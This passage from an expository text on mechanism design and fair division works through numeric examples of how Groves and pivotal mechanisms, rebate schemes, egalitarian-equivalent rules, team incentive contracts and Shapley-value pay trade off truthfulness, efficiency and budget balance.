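It fails if there are gaps between the possible valuations. Suppose two heirs share a boat, and everyone knows that each values it at either 4 or 10. The boat goes to the heir who reports the higher value, or to the older heir if they tie, and the winner pays the other 3. This is efficient, balances the budget and gives no one a reason to lie. But if a valuation of 5 were also possible, a younger heir who valued the boat at 5 and faced a report of 4 would get only 2 by winning, and could get 3 by reporting 4 and losing the tie.

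Holmström called his result negative because it means that restricting people's valuations doesn't usually give us better mechanisms. The result also conflicts with some versions of the merit principle. Under a Groves mechanism, an agent's payoff rises with her own valuation only as much as the group's total does. As long as Greta takes the boat, the total is 10 whether Hugo values it at 3, 6 or 9, so he must get the same payoff in all three cases. The Shapley value pays him more the more he values the boat, which is why he can gain by exaggerating. So no truthful mechanism with efficient decisions can always produce the Shapley payoffs.

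### Why the budget can't always balance

Start with two heirs who value the boat at a and b. Under the pivotal mechanism, the winner pays the loser's valuation, which is min(a, b), the smaller of the two numbers. Every other Groves mechanism adds a rebate for each heir that depends only on the other's report. To balance the budget, the rebates would have to return exactly what the winner paid, so we would need two functions F and G with

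F(a) + G(b) = min(a, b) for all a and b.

The valuations 0 and 1 are enough to rule this out. If both heirs report 1, F(1) + G(1) = 1, and if both report 0, F(0) + G(0) = 0. If only one heir reports 1, nobody pays anything, so F(1) + G(0) = 0 and F(0) + G(1) = 0. The four terms add up to 1 by the first two equations but to 0 by the last two.

A similar check works for three heirs. We list every combination of the reports 0 and 1, and separate those with an even number of 1s from those with an odd number. Each heir's rebate does not depend on her own report, so it has the same sum over both lists. The winner pays 1 whenever at least two heirs report 1, which happens three times in the even list and once in the odd list. To balance the budget, the rebates would have to add up to 3 over the even list and 1 over the odd list, which is impossible because the two sums must be equal. With n heirs,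 the total payments in the two lists differ by n − 1.

According to Cavallo, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no mechanism combines truthful reports, efficient decisions and a balanced budget when people may have any valuations. Cavallo extends this result to mechanisms that treat everyone alike and assign any number of objects, when each person can use only one object and valuations vary smoothly.

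The budget can still balance by luck. In one of Cavallo's examples, three housemates have different valuations for three rooms and share a rent of $1,500. The pivotal mechanism collects an extra $100 from one of them. If any one housemate were absent, it would still collect $100 from the other two, so paying each housemate a third of that amount returns the full $100. The housemates then pay $566.67, $466.67 and $466.67. With other valuations, some money would be left over.

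### Returning part of the money

Martin Bailey proposed rebates of this kind in 1997, and Cavallo generalised them in 2006. We saw that for the boat, 2.67 of Greta's 6 still leaves the group. In general, with one object and n agents, this loss is

(2/n) × (the second-highest valuation − the third-highest valuation).

It therefore tends to be small in large groups. Cavallo simulated sales of a single object to people whose valuations were random numbers between 0 and 1, and measured how much of the object's value the group kept on average:

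| Number of people | Pivotal mechanism | With rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 77% |
| 5 | 20% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 98% |
| 15 | 7% | 99% |

But the rebates are much less effective when only one person goes without an object. With three people and two different objects, the group kept 53%, and with fifteen people and fourteen objects it kept only 32%.

The larger problem for the merit principle is that Iris gets more than Hugo, and a different rebate formula can't fix this. Take any mechanism that is truthful and efficient, treats the heirs alike, needs no outside money and never leaves anyone worse off than if she got nothing and paid nothing. Let r(x, y) be an heir's rebate when the other two report x and y.

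1. No rebate can be negative, for the same reason as in Moulin's characterisation of the pivotal mechanism.
2. If the reports are 10, 0 and 0, Greta pays nothing and there is nothing to return. So r(10, 0) = 0.
3. If the reports are 10, 6 and 0, Hugo's rebate is r(10, 0), which is 0, and Iris's is r(10, 6). The weak ranking condition says that Iris can't get more than Hugo, so r(10, 6) = 0 as well.

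The same steps work for any other pair of reports. The pivotal mechanism, which returns nothing, is therefore the only mechanism of this kind that satisfies even the weak ranking condition. If a mechanism returns some of the money and keeps truthful reports and efficient decisions, a smaller contributor will sometimes get more than a larger one.

Hugo also has a complaint as a co-owner, since his third of the boat is worth 2 to him and he gets only 0.67 for it. Moulin proved in 2010 that no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee each person an equal share of what the object is worth to her, as Hashimoto (2015) reports in *Strategy-Proof Rule in Probabilistic Allocation Problem of an Indivisible Good and Money*.

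### Returning all of it

We saw that if the heirs return Greta's 6 in equal parts, they get 6, 2 and 2. This division is an example of the egalitarian non-separable contribution solution, which gives each agent her last-place contribution plus an equal share, positive or negative, of whatever remains. For the three workers it gives 22, 10 and 4, as we saw when discussing Funaki and Koriyama's monotonicity conditions.

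Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, prove that taking the efficient decision and balancing the pivotal payments in this way always leads to this solution. They assume that the people involved know each other's valuations, and they don't claim that anyone would report truthfully to someone who didn't know them. Hugo would have a reason to misreport, because if he reports 9, Greta pays 9 and his refund rises from 2 to 3.

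The runner-up has less to gain from overstating his value under equal refunds than under the Shapley value, and the gain shrinks as the group grows. With n heirs, equal refunds give him 1/n for each unit he adds to his report, or 1/50 in a group of fifty, while the Shapley value gives him 1/2 however many heirs there are.

Heirs who know each other's valuations can also reach the Shapley payoffs without reporting anything to a planner. Funaki and colleagues propose a game in which one person names a price for every option, with the prices adding up to zero. The next person either accepts the prices and pays the price of the option they choose, or rejects the prices and chooses an option for free.

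Suppose only Greta and Hugo own the boat. If Greta names the prices, Hugo could reject them and take the boat, which is worth 6 to him. She therefore has to offer him 6 to let her have it, and keeps 4. If Hugo names the prices, Greta could reject them and take the boat for nothing, so she gets 10 and he gets 0. If a coin toss decides who goes first, Greta gets 7 and Hugo gets 3 on average, which are their Shapley values. With more people, each person who rejects the earlier prices starts the game again with those who come after her. In equilibrium everyone gets what she adds to the people after her, so a random order gives the Shapley value on average. Funaki and colleagues also design a round of bidding for places in the order, which gives everyone the Shapley value with certainty.

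If Greta doesn't know Hugo's valuation, she doesn't know how much to offer him. Another way to balance the budget in that case is to require only that telling the truth be best on average, given what people believe about each other. Holmström points to work from the 1970s by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that weakens the truthfulness requirement in this way.

Suppose Greta and Hugo each believe that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Each receives a payment from the other equal to the value the other would get on average, given the recipient's report. Someone who reports a leaves the boat to the other whenever the other's valuation is above a, so the payment is (144 − a²)/24. Greta receives 1.83 for her report of 10 and Hugo receives 4.50 for his report of 6, so she pays him a net 2.67. Their payoffs are 7.33 and 2.67, and no money leaves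 the group. Before Greta knows Hugo's report, her expected payoff is the expected total for both of them minus an amount she can't influence, so she does best by reporting truthfully.

But if she finds out that Hugo is going to report 6, she can report 6.1, pay him only 0.05 and keep 9.95. So this method fails if the heirs know each other's valuations, which is what the pricing game requires. Most siblings probably know something about each other's valuations but not everything, so it's hard to rely on either method.

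### Accepting some inefficient decisions

We can also give up the efficient decision and keep truthful reports and a balanced budget. But Hashimoto reports a 2015 result by Kato and colleagues that, for a single object, no truthful and balanced rule treats people with equal valuations equally unless it uses lotteries.

His own rule does use a lottery. Each heir starts with a one-third chance of getting the boat. Iris sells her chance to Greta for 2, which is a third of Hugo's valuation of 6. Hugo keeps his chance, because if he could sell it too, he would set the price himself and would exaggerate his valuation. Greta therefore gets the boat with probability 2/3 and Hugo gets it with probability 1/3. After the payment, Greta's expected payoff is 4.67, Hugo's is 2, and Iris has 2 in money.

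| | Greta | Hugo | Iris | Lost | Truthful whatever the others report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Bailey's rebates | 4.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 | Yes |
| Hashimoto's lottery | 4.67 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Equal refunds | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 | No |

At these valuations, Hugo does better under the lottery than with Bailey's rebates, and nobody does worse. The lottery also satisfies the weak ranking condition and gives everyone at least a third of what the boat is worth to her. Hashimoto proves that no other truthful rule could make someone better off without ever making anyone worse off. But the lottery loses a third of the difference between the two highest valuations, so it loses a lot when one person values the object far more than everyone else. If Hugo's valuation were 3, the lottery would lose 2.33 and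 the rebates only 0.67.

In *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, Moulin and Shenker (2001) study a different problem, in which each person either receives a service or doesn't, and the users have to cover its cost. They assume that the cost of adding a given user never rises as others join. Their best-known mechanism uses the Shapley value to divide the cost instead of the benefits. It first offers the service to everyone at their Shapley share of the cost. If some people aren't willing to pay their shares, it drops them, recalculates the shares for the rest and repeats the offer until everyone who remains is willing to pay.

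For example, suppose three cottages can connect to a water main, and the work costs 12 however many connect. If the connection is worth 13, 7 and 5 to the owners, each pays 4 and their payoffs are 9, 3 and 1. The owner who values the connection most gains most, as the ranking condition requires.

No owner can gain by lying about her valuation. Her report only determines how long she stays in. When others drop out, her share can rise but never fall, so she won't miss a lower share later by refusing one above her valuation. If she refuses a share below her valuation, she gives up a chance to gain. This works because everyone knows the cost, so nobody can change the Shapley shares by misstating a valuation, the way Hugo could with the boat.

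But suppose the connection is worth 11, 5.5 and 3.5 to the three owners. Together they value it at 20, which is 8 more than it costs. The third owner won't pay 4, so she drops out. The second then won't pay 6, and the first won't pay the full 12. Nobody gets water, and the group loses the surplus of 8.

| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the connection | 11 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
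| Share when three remain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share when two remain | 6 | 6 | – |
| Share when one remains | 12 | – | – |

The pivotal mechanism would connect all three, but the first owner would pay only 3 and the others nothing, so someone else would have to contribute 9. Moulin and Shenker show that for this kind of problem no truthful mechanism can both exactly cover the cost and always serve the right people. They also characterise the mechanisms that cover the cost and prevent even groups from gaining by lying together. Among these, the one with Shapley shares has the smallest worst-case loss. With three owners and a fixed cost of 12, its loss comes close to 10 when the valuations are just below 12, 6 and 4.

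### Egalitarian equivalence with private valuations

The egalitarian-equivalent rule gave the heirs a reason to lie because its payments always added up to zero. Without that requirement, an egalitarian-equivalent rule can be truthful. *Egalitarian-equivalent Groves mechanisms in the allocation of heterogenous objects* (Yengin, 2012) characterises all the mechanisms that are egalitarian-equivalent, truthful and efficient when there are several different objects. For the boat, we can find two of them by hand.

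- Greta gets the boat, and an outsider pays Hugo and Iris 10 each. All three are as well off as with 10 in money, and the outsider pays 20.
- Greta gets the boat and pays 8, Hugo pays 2 and Iris pays 6. Each is exactly as well off as if she or he had bought the boat for 8. The payoffs are 2, −2 and −6, and 16 leaves the group.

Both are Groves mechanisms, so nobody can gain by lying, but neither is attractive. In the first, the outsider's bill has no upper limit, because it is twice the highest valuation. Charging everyone a fixed entry fee doesn't cap the bill, since the fee can't rise with the reports. Yengin therefore also studies which of the mechanisms keep the deficit within a limit. The second never needs outside money, but Iris pays 6 and gets nothing in return.

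We saw that if nobody may receive money or end up worse off than with nothing, an egalitarian-equivalent rule has to charge Greta her full valuation of 10. In *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, Kurashita and Sakai show that a truthful rule can't sell her the boat on those terms. If she valued it at 11, she would have to pay 11, but she could report 10 and save 1. So nobody gets the boat, and all 10 units of value are lost.

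There are exceptions when everyone who goes without an object has the same valuation. If Hugo and Iris both valued the boat at 6, Greta could pay 6 for it, and each of the three would be exactly as well off as if they had bought it at that price. With two identical boats, only Iris would go without, so the problem wouldn't arise. Greta and Hugo would each pay 2, as in Vickrey's auction.

Kurashita and Sakai restore efficient decisions by ruling out only obvious lies. A lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the truth's best, or its worst possible result is better than the truth's worst. In the mechanism they find best for the agents, Greta pays 10 for the boat. She could save money by reporting 7, but this lie isn't obvious. If the others valued the boat at 0, she would get it for free with either report, and her worst possible payoff is 0 with either. This is weak protection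 against lying, because Greta only needs to suspect that Hugo's valuation is below 7 to see that reporting 7 would save her 3.

Balancing the budget remains impossible even when valuations can take only a few values. Kurashita and Sakai cite a 2004 result by Shinji Ohseto that rules out any truthful, balanced and egalitarian-equivalent mechanism for identical objects if there are at least three valuations that everyone could have. They also report that in 2014 Chun and colleagues characterised the truthful, efficient and egalitarian-equivalent mechanisms for queues. In a queue, the efficient order serves people with higher waiting costs first, and money compensates those who wait longer. None of these queueing mechanisms balances the budget.

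Adding a second fairness requirement can make the problem harder still. Yengin (2017) considers people dividing up tasks, where each person may take on several. If doing two tasks together costs a person more than doing them separately, there may be no way to make an efficient assignment both egalitarian-equivalent and envy-free. If doing tasks together never costs more, some truthful mechanisms achieve both.

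### Coming close to the Shapley value

We could also try to pay people a guaranteed fraction of their Shapley value. *Fair Diffusion Auctions* (Gu and Zhang, 2024) does this for auctions in which buyers can invite people they know. A buyer contributes by valuing the item highly or by bringing in someone who does. Existing auctions of this kind pay many contributors nothing.

Their auction puts the seller and all the buyers in a random order and goes through them one at a time. A buyer's turn counts only if the seller has already reached her, directly or through a chain of invitations. If she values the item more than everyone else reached so far, she wins it and pays the highest of their valuations. If she instead brings in someone with a higher valuation, she receives the amount by which this raises the highest valuation. The auction ends when someone wins the item or everyone has had a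 turn.

Each buyer gets what she adds to those who came before her, as long as the item is still available. This payoff has the same form as a pivotal payoff, so she has no reason to lie or hide her contacts. Averaged over the random orders, her payoff is close to her Shapley value. Gu and Zhang prove that with one item for sale, every buyer's expected payoff is between half her Shapley value and the full value.

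The guarantee is expensive. Suppose the seller already knows both buyers, who value the item at 10 and 6. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Result | Payoff of the buyer with 10 | Payoff of the buyer with 6 | Payment to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 10, 6 | The first buyer wins | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller, 6, 10 | The second buyer wins | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 10, seller, 6 | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
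| 6, seller, 10 | The first buyer wins | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 6, seller | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 10, seller | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The buyers do well compared with their Shapley values, but the seller gets 1 instead of 6. The auction fails to sell the item half the time, and the three together get only 4.33 of a possible 10. An ordinary Vickrey auction would always sell the item to the first buyer for 6, leaving her with 4 and the other buyer with nothing.

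The seller can even lose money. In one of Gu and Zhang's examples, the highest valuation so far is 5 when a buyer brings in someone who values the item at 10. The seller pays the buyer 5. The person she brought in has already had his turn and can't buy the item, and nobody who comes later values it at more than 10, so the item goes unsold and the seller loses 5.

With k identical items, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1) of the Shapley value. In simulations with six buyers and two to five items, the buyers always got more than 2/5 of it. Paying them their full Shapley values is impossible without a deficit, because everyone's payoffs, including the seller's, would have to add up to the highest possible total. That requires an efficient decision every time, and in some networks a truthful auction can't always decide efficiently without a deficit. Gu and Zhang leave open whether a truthful auction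 could guarantee buyers some smaller fraction without ever costing the seller money.

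## When effort is chosen and talent is hidden

Workers can change how much they contribute by working less, whereas the heirs and bidders in the last section could only lie about what they wanted. A rule that divides output fairly may therefore give workers a weak incentive to produce it.

The two movers, Olga and Tom, can earn 12 by carrying a sofa upstairs together. Suppose the work costs Olga 7, because she has a bad back, and Tom 3, so that doing the job creates a surplus of 12 − 10 = 2. The Shapley value pays them 6 each. Olga would be 1 worse off than if she stayed at home, so she refuses, and the surplus is lost.

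The Shapley value can also lead too many agents to work, as with the two locksmiths, either of whom can open the door alone. Suppose the job earns 12 and going costs each of them 5. If only one goes, the surplus is 7. But the Shapley value pays a second locksmith 6 for turning up, which is more than his cost, so both go and the surplus falls to 2.

Last-place pay gives the right incentives in both cases. If a worker gets exactly what she adds to the output and bears her own cost, she gains from working only when her work adds to the group's surplus. Olga and Tom would get 12 each and both would work, but their pay would total 24 and the sofa brings in only 12. The locksmiths would get nothing if both turned up, so one would stay at home and the other would get the full 12.

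| | Movers | Locksmiths |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible surplus | 2, if both work | 7, if one works |
| Surplus under Shapley pay | 0 | 2 |
| Surplus under last-place pay | 2 | 7 |
| Total last-place pay if both work | 24 | 0 |

Even last-place pay doesn't guarantee the best outcome for the movers. If Tom stays at home, Olga adds nothing by turning up, so neither of them working is also an equilibrium.

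Both mistakes arise because the Shapley value, with two workers, pays for extra effort at the average of what it would add if the colleague did nothing and what it adds given what the colleague actually does. Only the second amount affects the surplus. Shapley pay is therefore too low for people who complement each other, too high for people who duplicate each other, and right when nobody's effort changes what a colleague's effort produces.

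We could fix this by subtracting the costs of effort first and then applying the Shapley value to the surplus. Olga and Tom would then gain 1 each, so Olga would get 8 and Tom 4. One locksmith would do the job for 8.50 and the other would get 3.50 for staying at home. But we would have to know the costs, and Olga could raise her pay to 8.50 by claiming that the work costs her 8. This method also pays Olga twice as much as Tom for the same contribution to the output, because she finds the work harder.

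### When only the total is visible

Dividing the 12 into 8 and 4 gets the sofa upstairs without any outside money. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this is impossible when people can vary their effort gradually and only the team's total output is observable.

Suppose two partners make jam, and each hour of work adds 12 to their takings. Working h hours costs a partner h², so each further hour is harder than the one before. Their surplus, the takings minus both partners' costs, is largest when each works 6 hours. They then take 144 at a cost of 36 each, leaving 72. But if they split the takings equally, an hour's work brings a partner only 6, and each stops after 3 hours. The takings fall to 72 and the surplus to 54. A larger share for one partner would make her work longer, but the other would work less.

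Each partner will choose 6 hours only if she gains the whole 12 from working an hour more and loses the whole 12 from working an hour less. This can't be true of both partners, because together they gain or lose only 12. In general, if a team divides its output x by a smooth rule, efficient effort requires each member's pay to rise by 1 when x rises by 1, but budget balance requires the members' total pay to rise by only 1.

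Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because a team might use a rule that isn't smooth, such as a bonus for reaching a target. His full proof covers those rules too. He supposes that everyone is working efficiently and asks how much each of the n members would have to slack to lower output by the same small amount ε.

1. At the efficient level, a little more work costs a member as much as it produces. Each member would therefore save about ε in effort.
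2. To deter her, her pay must fall by at least that much when output falls by ε.
3. Nobody can tell who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall, by about nε in total.
4. Under budget balance, total pay falls by exactly ε, so at least one member gains by slacking.

The argument doesn't apply to the movers because neither can slack slightly. The sofa either reaches the top or it doesn't, so each would lose all their pay by staying away.

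The proof also assumes that people value an extra unit of money equally whether they are rich or poor. Rasmusen (1987) points out that the result can fail when people are averse to risk. A team could respond to a shortfall by fining one member at random and giving the money to the others. The budget still balances, but everyone dislikes the gamble, so the threat can deter slacking.

Teams can also give up budget balance. The jam makers could agree to take 72 each if they reach 144, and to each lose the full shortfall if they don't. If one of them stops after 5 hours, the takings are 132 and each gets 60, so the remaining 12 has to be given to an outsider or thrown away. An hour's work is now worth the full 12 to each partner, and if they both work 6 hours, no money leaves the team. But the team must be able to commit itself to destroying output, as notes on *Holmstrom (1999)* point out, because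 both partners would rather share the spare 12 once they have it.

The problem disappears if somebody can see who did what. According to the notes, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed this kind of monitoring in 1972. If each partner's jam is labelled with her name, she can keep the 12 an hour she produces, and both will work 6 hours. These payments are also their Shapley payoffs, because neither partner's work affects what the other's produces. When people's work does interact, the Shapley value still gives them the wrong incentives, but a team that sees everyone's effort can instead take money from the person who slacked and give it to the rest. Total pay then no longer has to fall by more than output.

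Some employers rank colleagues against each other to make them work harder. Holmström concluded that such comparisons help only by providing information. If two farmers share the same weather, one farmer's harvest helps show whether the other had bad luck or was lazy. Competition has no value of its own in his model, so the need to motivate people does not justify the ranking condition in general.

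### Identical workers, unequal pay

In 2004, Eyal Winter found a case in which good incentives conflict with equal treatment, a result Hatakeyama (2025) restates in *Incentives and discrimination*. An employer sees only whether a project succeeds, and promises each worker a bonus if it does. She wants to spend as little as possible on bonuses, but the only equilibrium must be the one in which everybody works.

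Suppose there are two identical workers, and effort costs each of them 3. The project never succeeds if neither works, succeeds 25% of the time if one works, and always succeeds if both do. A bonus of 4 each for success is enough to keep both at work, because slacking lowers a worker's chance of the bonus by 75 percentage points, an expected loss of 3. But if both are idle, neither wants to start, since a 25% chance of 4 is worth only 1.

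To rule this out, the employer needs one worker who would work even if her colleague didn't, which takes a bonus of 12. The colleague can then count on her, so 4 is enough for him. The total is 16, plus a little extra to break the ties. Equal bonuses would have to be 12 each, or 24 in total.

The two workers add the same amount to every group, so the ranking condition requires equal pay, but the cheapest scheme pays one of them three times as much as the other. According to Hatakeyama, Winter found that the cheapest scheme pays identical workers unequally exactly when there are increasing returns, meaning that each worker who joins raises the chance of success by more than the one before. With diminishing returns, the cheapest bonus is a worker's cost divided by her contribution when she joins last, which is the same for identical workers.

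Winter's working paper, *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), adds that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in pay. If effort costs one of our two workers 2.90 instead of 3, the cheapest option is to give her the large bonus, so she gets 11.60 and her colleague gets 4.

Hatakeyama shows that the inequality disappears if the employer can also choose how to organise the work. In his example, two consultants prepare an analysis and a report. If each does one task, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of both tasks, the project has a 50% chance of success when only one of them works. For our two workers, that arrangement would need bonuses of only 6 each. So the unequal bonuses partly result from a bad division of labour. But his result assumes that the employer can choose from a very wide range of arrangements, and many jobs don't allow that.

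When workers differ, the cheapest contract can even give the smaller contributor a larger share. In an example from *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025), success is worth 1 and effort costs each of two workers 0.05. One worker's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points and the other's by 25. The cheapest contract that motivates both gives the larger contributor 10% of the proceeds and the smaller contributor 20%. The larger contributor needs a smaller share because that worker's effort does more to raise the chance of being paid.

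Chen and colleagues call a contract fair if no two workers would want to exchange shares, given that either might stop working afterward. They show that the most profitable fair contract sets a minimum share and pays more only to workers who wouldn't work for that minimum. Here the larger contributor gets the minimum, 13.3%, and the smaller one still gets 20%. If they exchanged shares, the smaller contributor would stop working, which would make success less likely and leave the larger contributor no better off with 20%. The contract removes envy in this sense, but it doesn't satisfy the ranking condition.

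Equal shares do satisfy the weak ranking condition, but in this example they lower the employer's expected profit from 0.525 to 0.45, while the contract with a minimum share leaves her 0.50. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) works out the largest possible loss when contributions have diminishing returns. With two workers, equal pay can reduce the highest possible profit to about 59% of the unrestricted level, and the worst case gets worse roughly with the logarithm of the number of workers. Allowing some inequality reduces the loss a good deal. If the highest share can be up to ten times the lowest, a firm of 100 people can always make at least a third of the unrestricted profit.

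### When fair pay leads to an equilibrium

If everyone's contribution is visible, a firm can pay workers the Shapley value of whatever they choose to do. Demeze-Jouatsa, Pongou and Tondji (2021) prove in *A Free and Fair Economy* that a pure equilibrium then always exists, meaning a set of choices, made without randomising, from which nobody wants to deviate alone.

Their proof rules out cycles in which people change their actions one at a time, each gains from her own change, and everyone ends up back at their original action. As in the proof of Young's theorem, we can split the output into the dividends of different groups. The members of a group always share its dividend equally, and nobody else's action affects it. When everyone is back at their original action, every dividend is back at its original value, so the gains along the way must add up to zero and can't all have been positive.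 Since there are no such cycles and the number of actions is finite, people who change only when they gain must eventually stop.

The equilibrium can still be very bad. In one example, two agents can produce 13 together, with Shapley payoffs of 8 and 5. The second agent then switches to an action that would produce 12 if the first agent did nothing, up from 0. The switch lowers their joint output to 7 but raises his pay to 8, because his pay includes half of what he would produce alone. The first agent's pay falls to −1, so she changes her action as well, and they end up with 1.5 and 0.5.

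This can't happen when the technology is monotonic, which means roughly that each agent can rank her actions from less to more productive whatever the others do. Shapley pay rises with marginal contributions, so everyone picks her most productive action, and output is as high as possible. If the ranking is strict, this is the only equilibrium.

The efficiency result supports paying the Shapley value, but it assumes that people care only about their pay. Moving sofas is monotonic, since an extra mover never lowers the output, yet Olga still refuses. In an application to firms, Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues add costs of effort and show that an equilibrium still exists. The proof hardly changes, because a person's own cost also returns to its starting point after a cycle. But the equilibrium may be one in which nobody works.

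They also consider the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division from earlier. These always have an equilibrium too, and if the group shares enough of the output equally, at least one equilibrium is efficient. In the example with the 13, sharing half equally is enough, because the second agent then bears enough of the lost output to keep his old action. But this result also leaves out the cost of effort. Equal sharing would bring the jam makers back to 3 hours of work, from the 6 they would choose under the Shapley value.

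*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that a rule for sharing costs or revenue guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium in all games only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value. The worths used to compute that value may differ from the actual ones.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The guarantee depends on sharing the output itself, but a video platform or music service often sets aside a fixed budget for the people who supply it. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Each creator decides whether to take part, at a cost only she knows, and the platform pays for contributions without asking about costs. The paper gives the example of Parallel, a company building a search engine for AI agents, which pays publishers according to estimates of their Shapley values.

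If the platform divides its budget in proportion to the creators' Shapley values, there may be no pure equilibrium. Here is one version of the example they use to prove it, scaled to a budget of 60. Four creators would be worth 20, 17, 48 and 41 on their own, and taking part costs them 15, 10, 12 and 20. Some of their work overlaps, which reduces the total by 2 for creators 1 and 2, by 5 for 2 and 3, by 10 for 2 and 4, and by 31 for 3 and 4. Creator 3 always wants to take part, but the others keep changing their minds:

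| Taking part | Total value | Next change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 68 | 2 joins | Pay of 10.38 would exceed the cost of 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 78 | 1 leaves | Pay of 14.62 is below the cost of 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 60 | 4 joins | Pay of 20.50 would exceed the cost of 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 60 | 2 leaves | Pay of 9.50 is below the cost of 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 58 | 1 joins | Pay of 15.38 would exceed the cost of 15 |
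| 1, 3 and 4 | 78 | 4 leaves | Pay of 19.62 is below the cost of 20 |

After the last change, creators 1 and 3 are left and the cycle starts again. No other combination is stable either. The argument about dividends doesn't help, because the amount of money per unit of value changes whenever somebody joins or leaves. The third change also shows the weakness we saw with the locksmiths, because creator 4 would get a third of the budget despite adding nothing to what creators 2 and 3 are worth together.

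Anagnostides and colleagues propose paying by last-place contribution instead. If the creators in the set S take part and the budget is B, creator i gets

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S).

They assume that an extra creator never lowers the total value and never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, an assumption that excludes the movers. Last-place contributions then add up to at most the total value, as we saw with the pivotal mechanism, so the payments stay within the budget.

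If every cost cᵢ is below B, this rule always has a pure equilibrium. A creator outside S gains by joining exactly when

(1 − cᵢ/B) × v(S together with i) > v(S).

So whenever somebody joins or leaves for her own benefit, the product of v(S) and each participant's factor (1 − cᵢ/B) goes up. It can't go up forever, so the changes must stop. In the example, they stop with either creators 1 and 3, worth 68, or creators 2 and 3, worth 60. The best group the platform could afford if it knew all the costs would be worth 78.

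We can also limit how far an equilibrium falls short of that best group. Let λ be the highest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. In equilibrium, each creator who stays out would add at most v(S) × (cᵢ/B) / (1 − λ). The members of the best group have total costs of at most B, so together they would add at most v(S) / (1 − λ). Therefore

best value / equilibrium value ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − λ) = (2 − λ)/(1 − λ).

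If no creator's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the platform gets at least 47% of the best value. This guarantee approaches half the best value as individual costs become tiny relative to the budget, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee a larger share.

The result compares values without subtracting the creators' costs, so the surplus could fall short by more. Creators may also need an enormous number of changes to reach an equilibrium. If they instead learn from experience and settle into a pattern of varying choices, Shapley pay achieves nearly the same bound on average, so the case against it is more about stability than about the value it produces.

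An earlier result gives both rules some support when effort is limited rather than costly. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) considers people who divide a fixed amount of time among several projects with diminishing returns. If each project pays everyone at least what she adds by joining last, as the Shapley value does, every equilibrium produces at least half of the highest possible value. If people instead bear a cost for each hour they work, a weaker guarantee holds when each hour costs more than the last, but when every hour costs the same, efficiency can fall as the number of people grows.

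### When the tax office sees only income

The egalitarian-equivalent rule needs more information than any of these schemes, because it has to separate effort from talent. A tax office usually sees only income, which is the product of the two. The three potters earned 30, 10 and 15, and with a reference talent of 1 the rule paid them 20, 20 and 15. If the tax office turned these payments into a schedule based on income, someone who earned 10 would receive 20, someone who earned 15 would receive 15, and someone who earned 30 would receive 20.

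Potter A makes 3 pots an hour, so she can earn 10 in 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of working 10 hours. She then looks like B and still gets 20. But the potters now earn 35 in total and are owed 55 under the schedule. When the tax office recomputes the budget, believing that A has B's talent, it pays A and B 13.33 each and C 8.33.

C is as talented as A and can also cut her income to 10. All three then look alike, and each gets 10. C works less than before and gets more than 8.33. B still works 10 hours and gets what she would have earned without any redistribution.

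| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with the original hours | 20 (10 hours) | 20 (10 hours) | 15 (5 hours) |
| Pay after A copies B | 13.33 (3⅓ hours) | 13.33 (10 hours) | 8.33 (5 hours) |
| Pay after A and C copy B | 10 (3⅓ hours) | 10 (10 hours) | 10 (3⅓ hours) |

No income tax schedule can fix this completely. For A and B to get equal pay for 10 hours each, incomes of 30 and 10 must lead to the same pay, but then A could earn 10 in a third of the time and be paid just as much. Talented people can match the incomes of less talented people with less effort, so a tax on income has to leave them some of the advantage of their talent.

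Economists call this kind of problem second-best, because the planner has to choose among imperfect outcomes. An exact rule is then of little use, so she needs a criterion for ranking the outcomes she can reach. In *Responsibility, talent, and compensation*, Van de gaer, Fleurbaey and Bossert (1999) extended the models of compensation to this setting and proposed several such criteria.

One way to build a criterion from the egalitarian-equivalent rule is to subtract from each potter's pay what her hours would earn at the reference talent. Under the ideal rule with a reference talent of 1, all three potters have 10 left. After A and C copy B, they have 6.67 left and B has nothing. If the planner can't make these amounts equal, she can at least look for the tax that makes the smallest as large as possible.

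Van de gaer and colleagues compare their criteria with approaches by John Roemer and by Van de gaer himself. In their survey, Fleurbaey and Maniquet associate those approaches with a different view of how to reward effort, which they call utilitarian. In one of the survey's examples, a person's welfare is her effort times the sum of her social background and the resources she receives. Background and effort can each be 1 or 3, the four combinations are equally common, and there are 4 units of resources per person.

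| | Resources, low effort | Resources, high effort | Welfare, low effort | Welfare, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral policy | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 | 6 | 18 |
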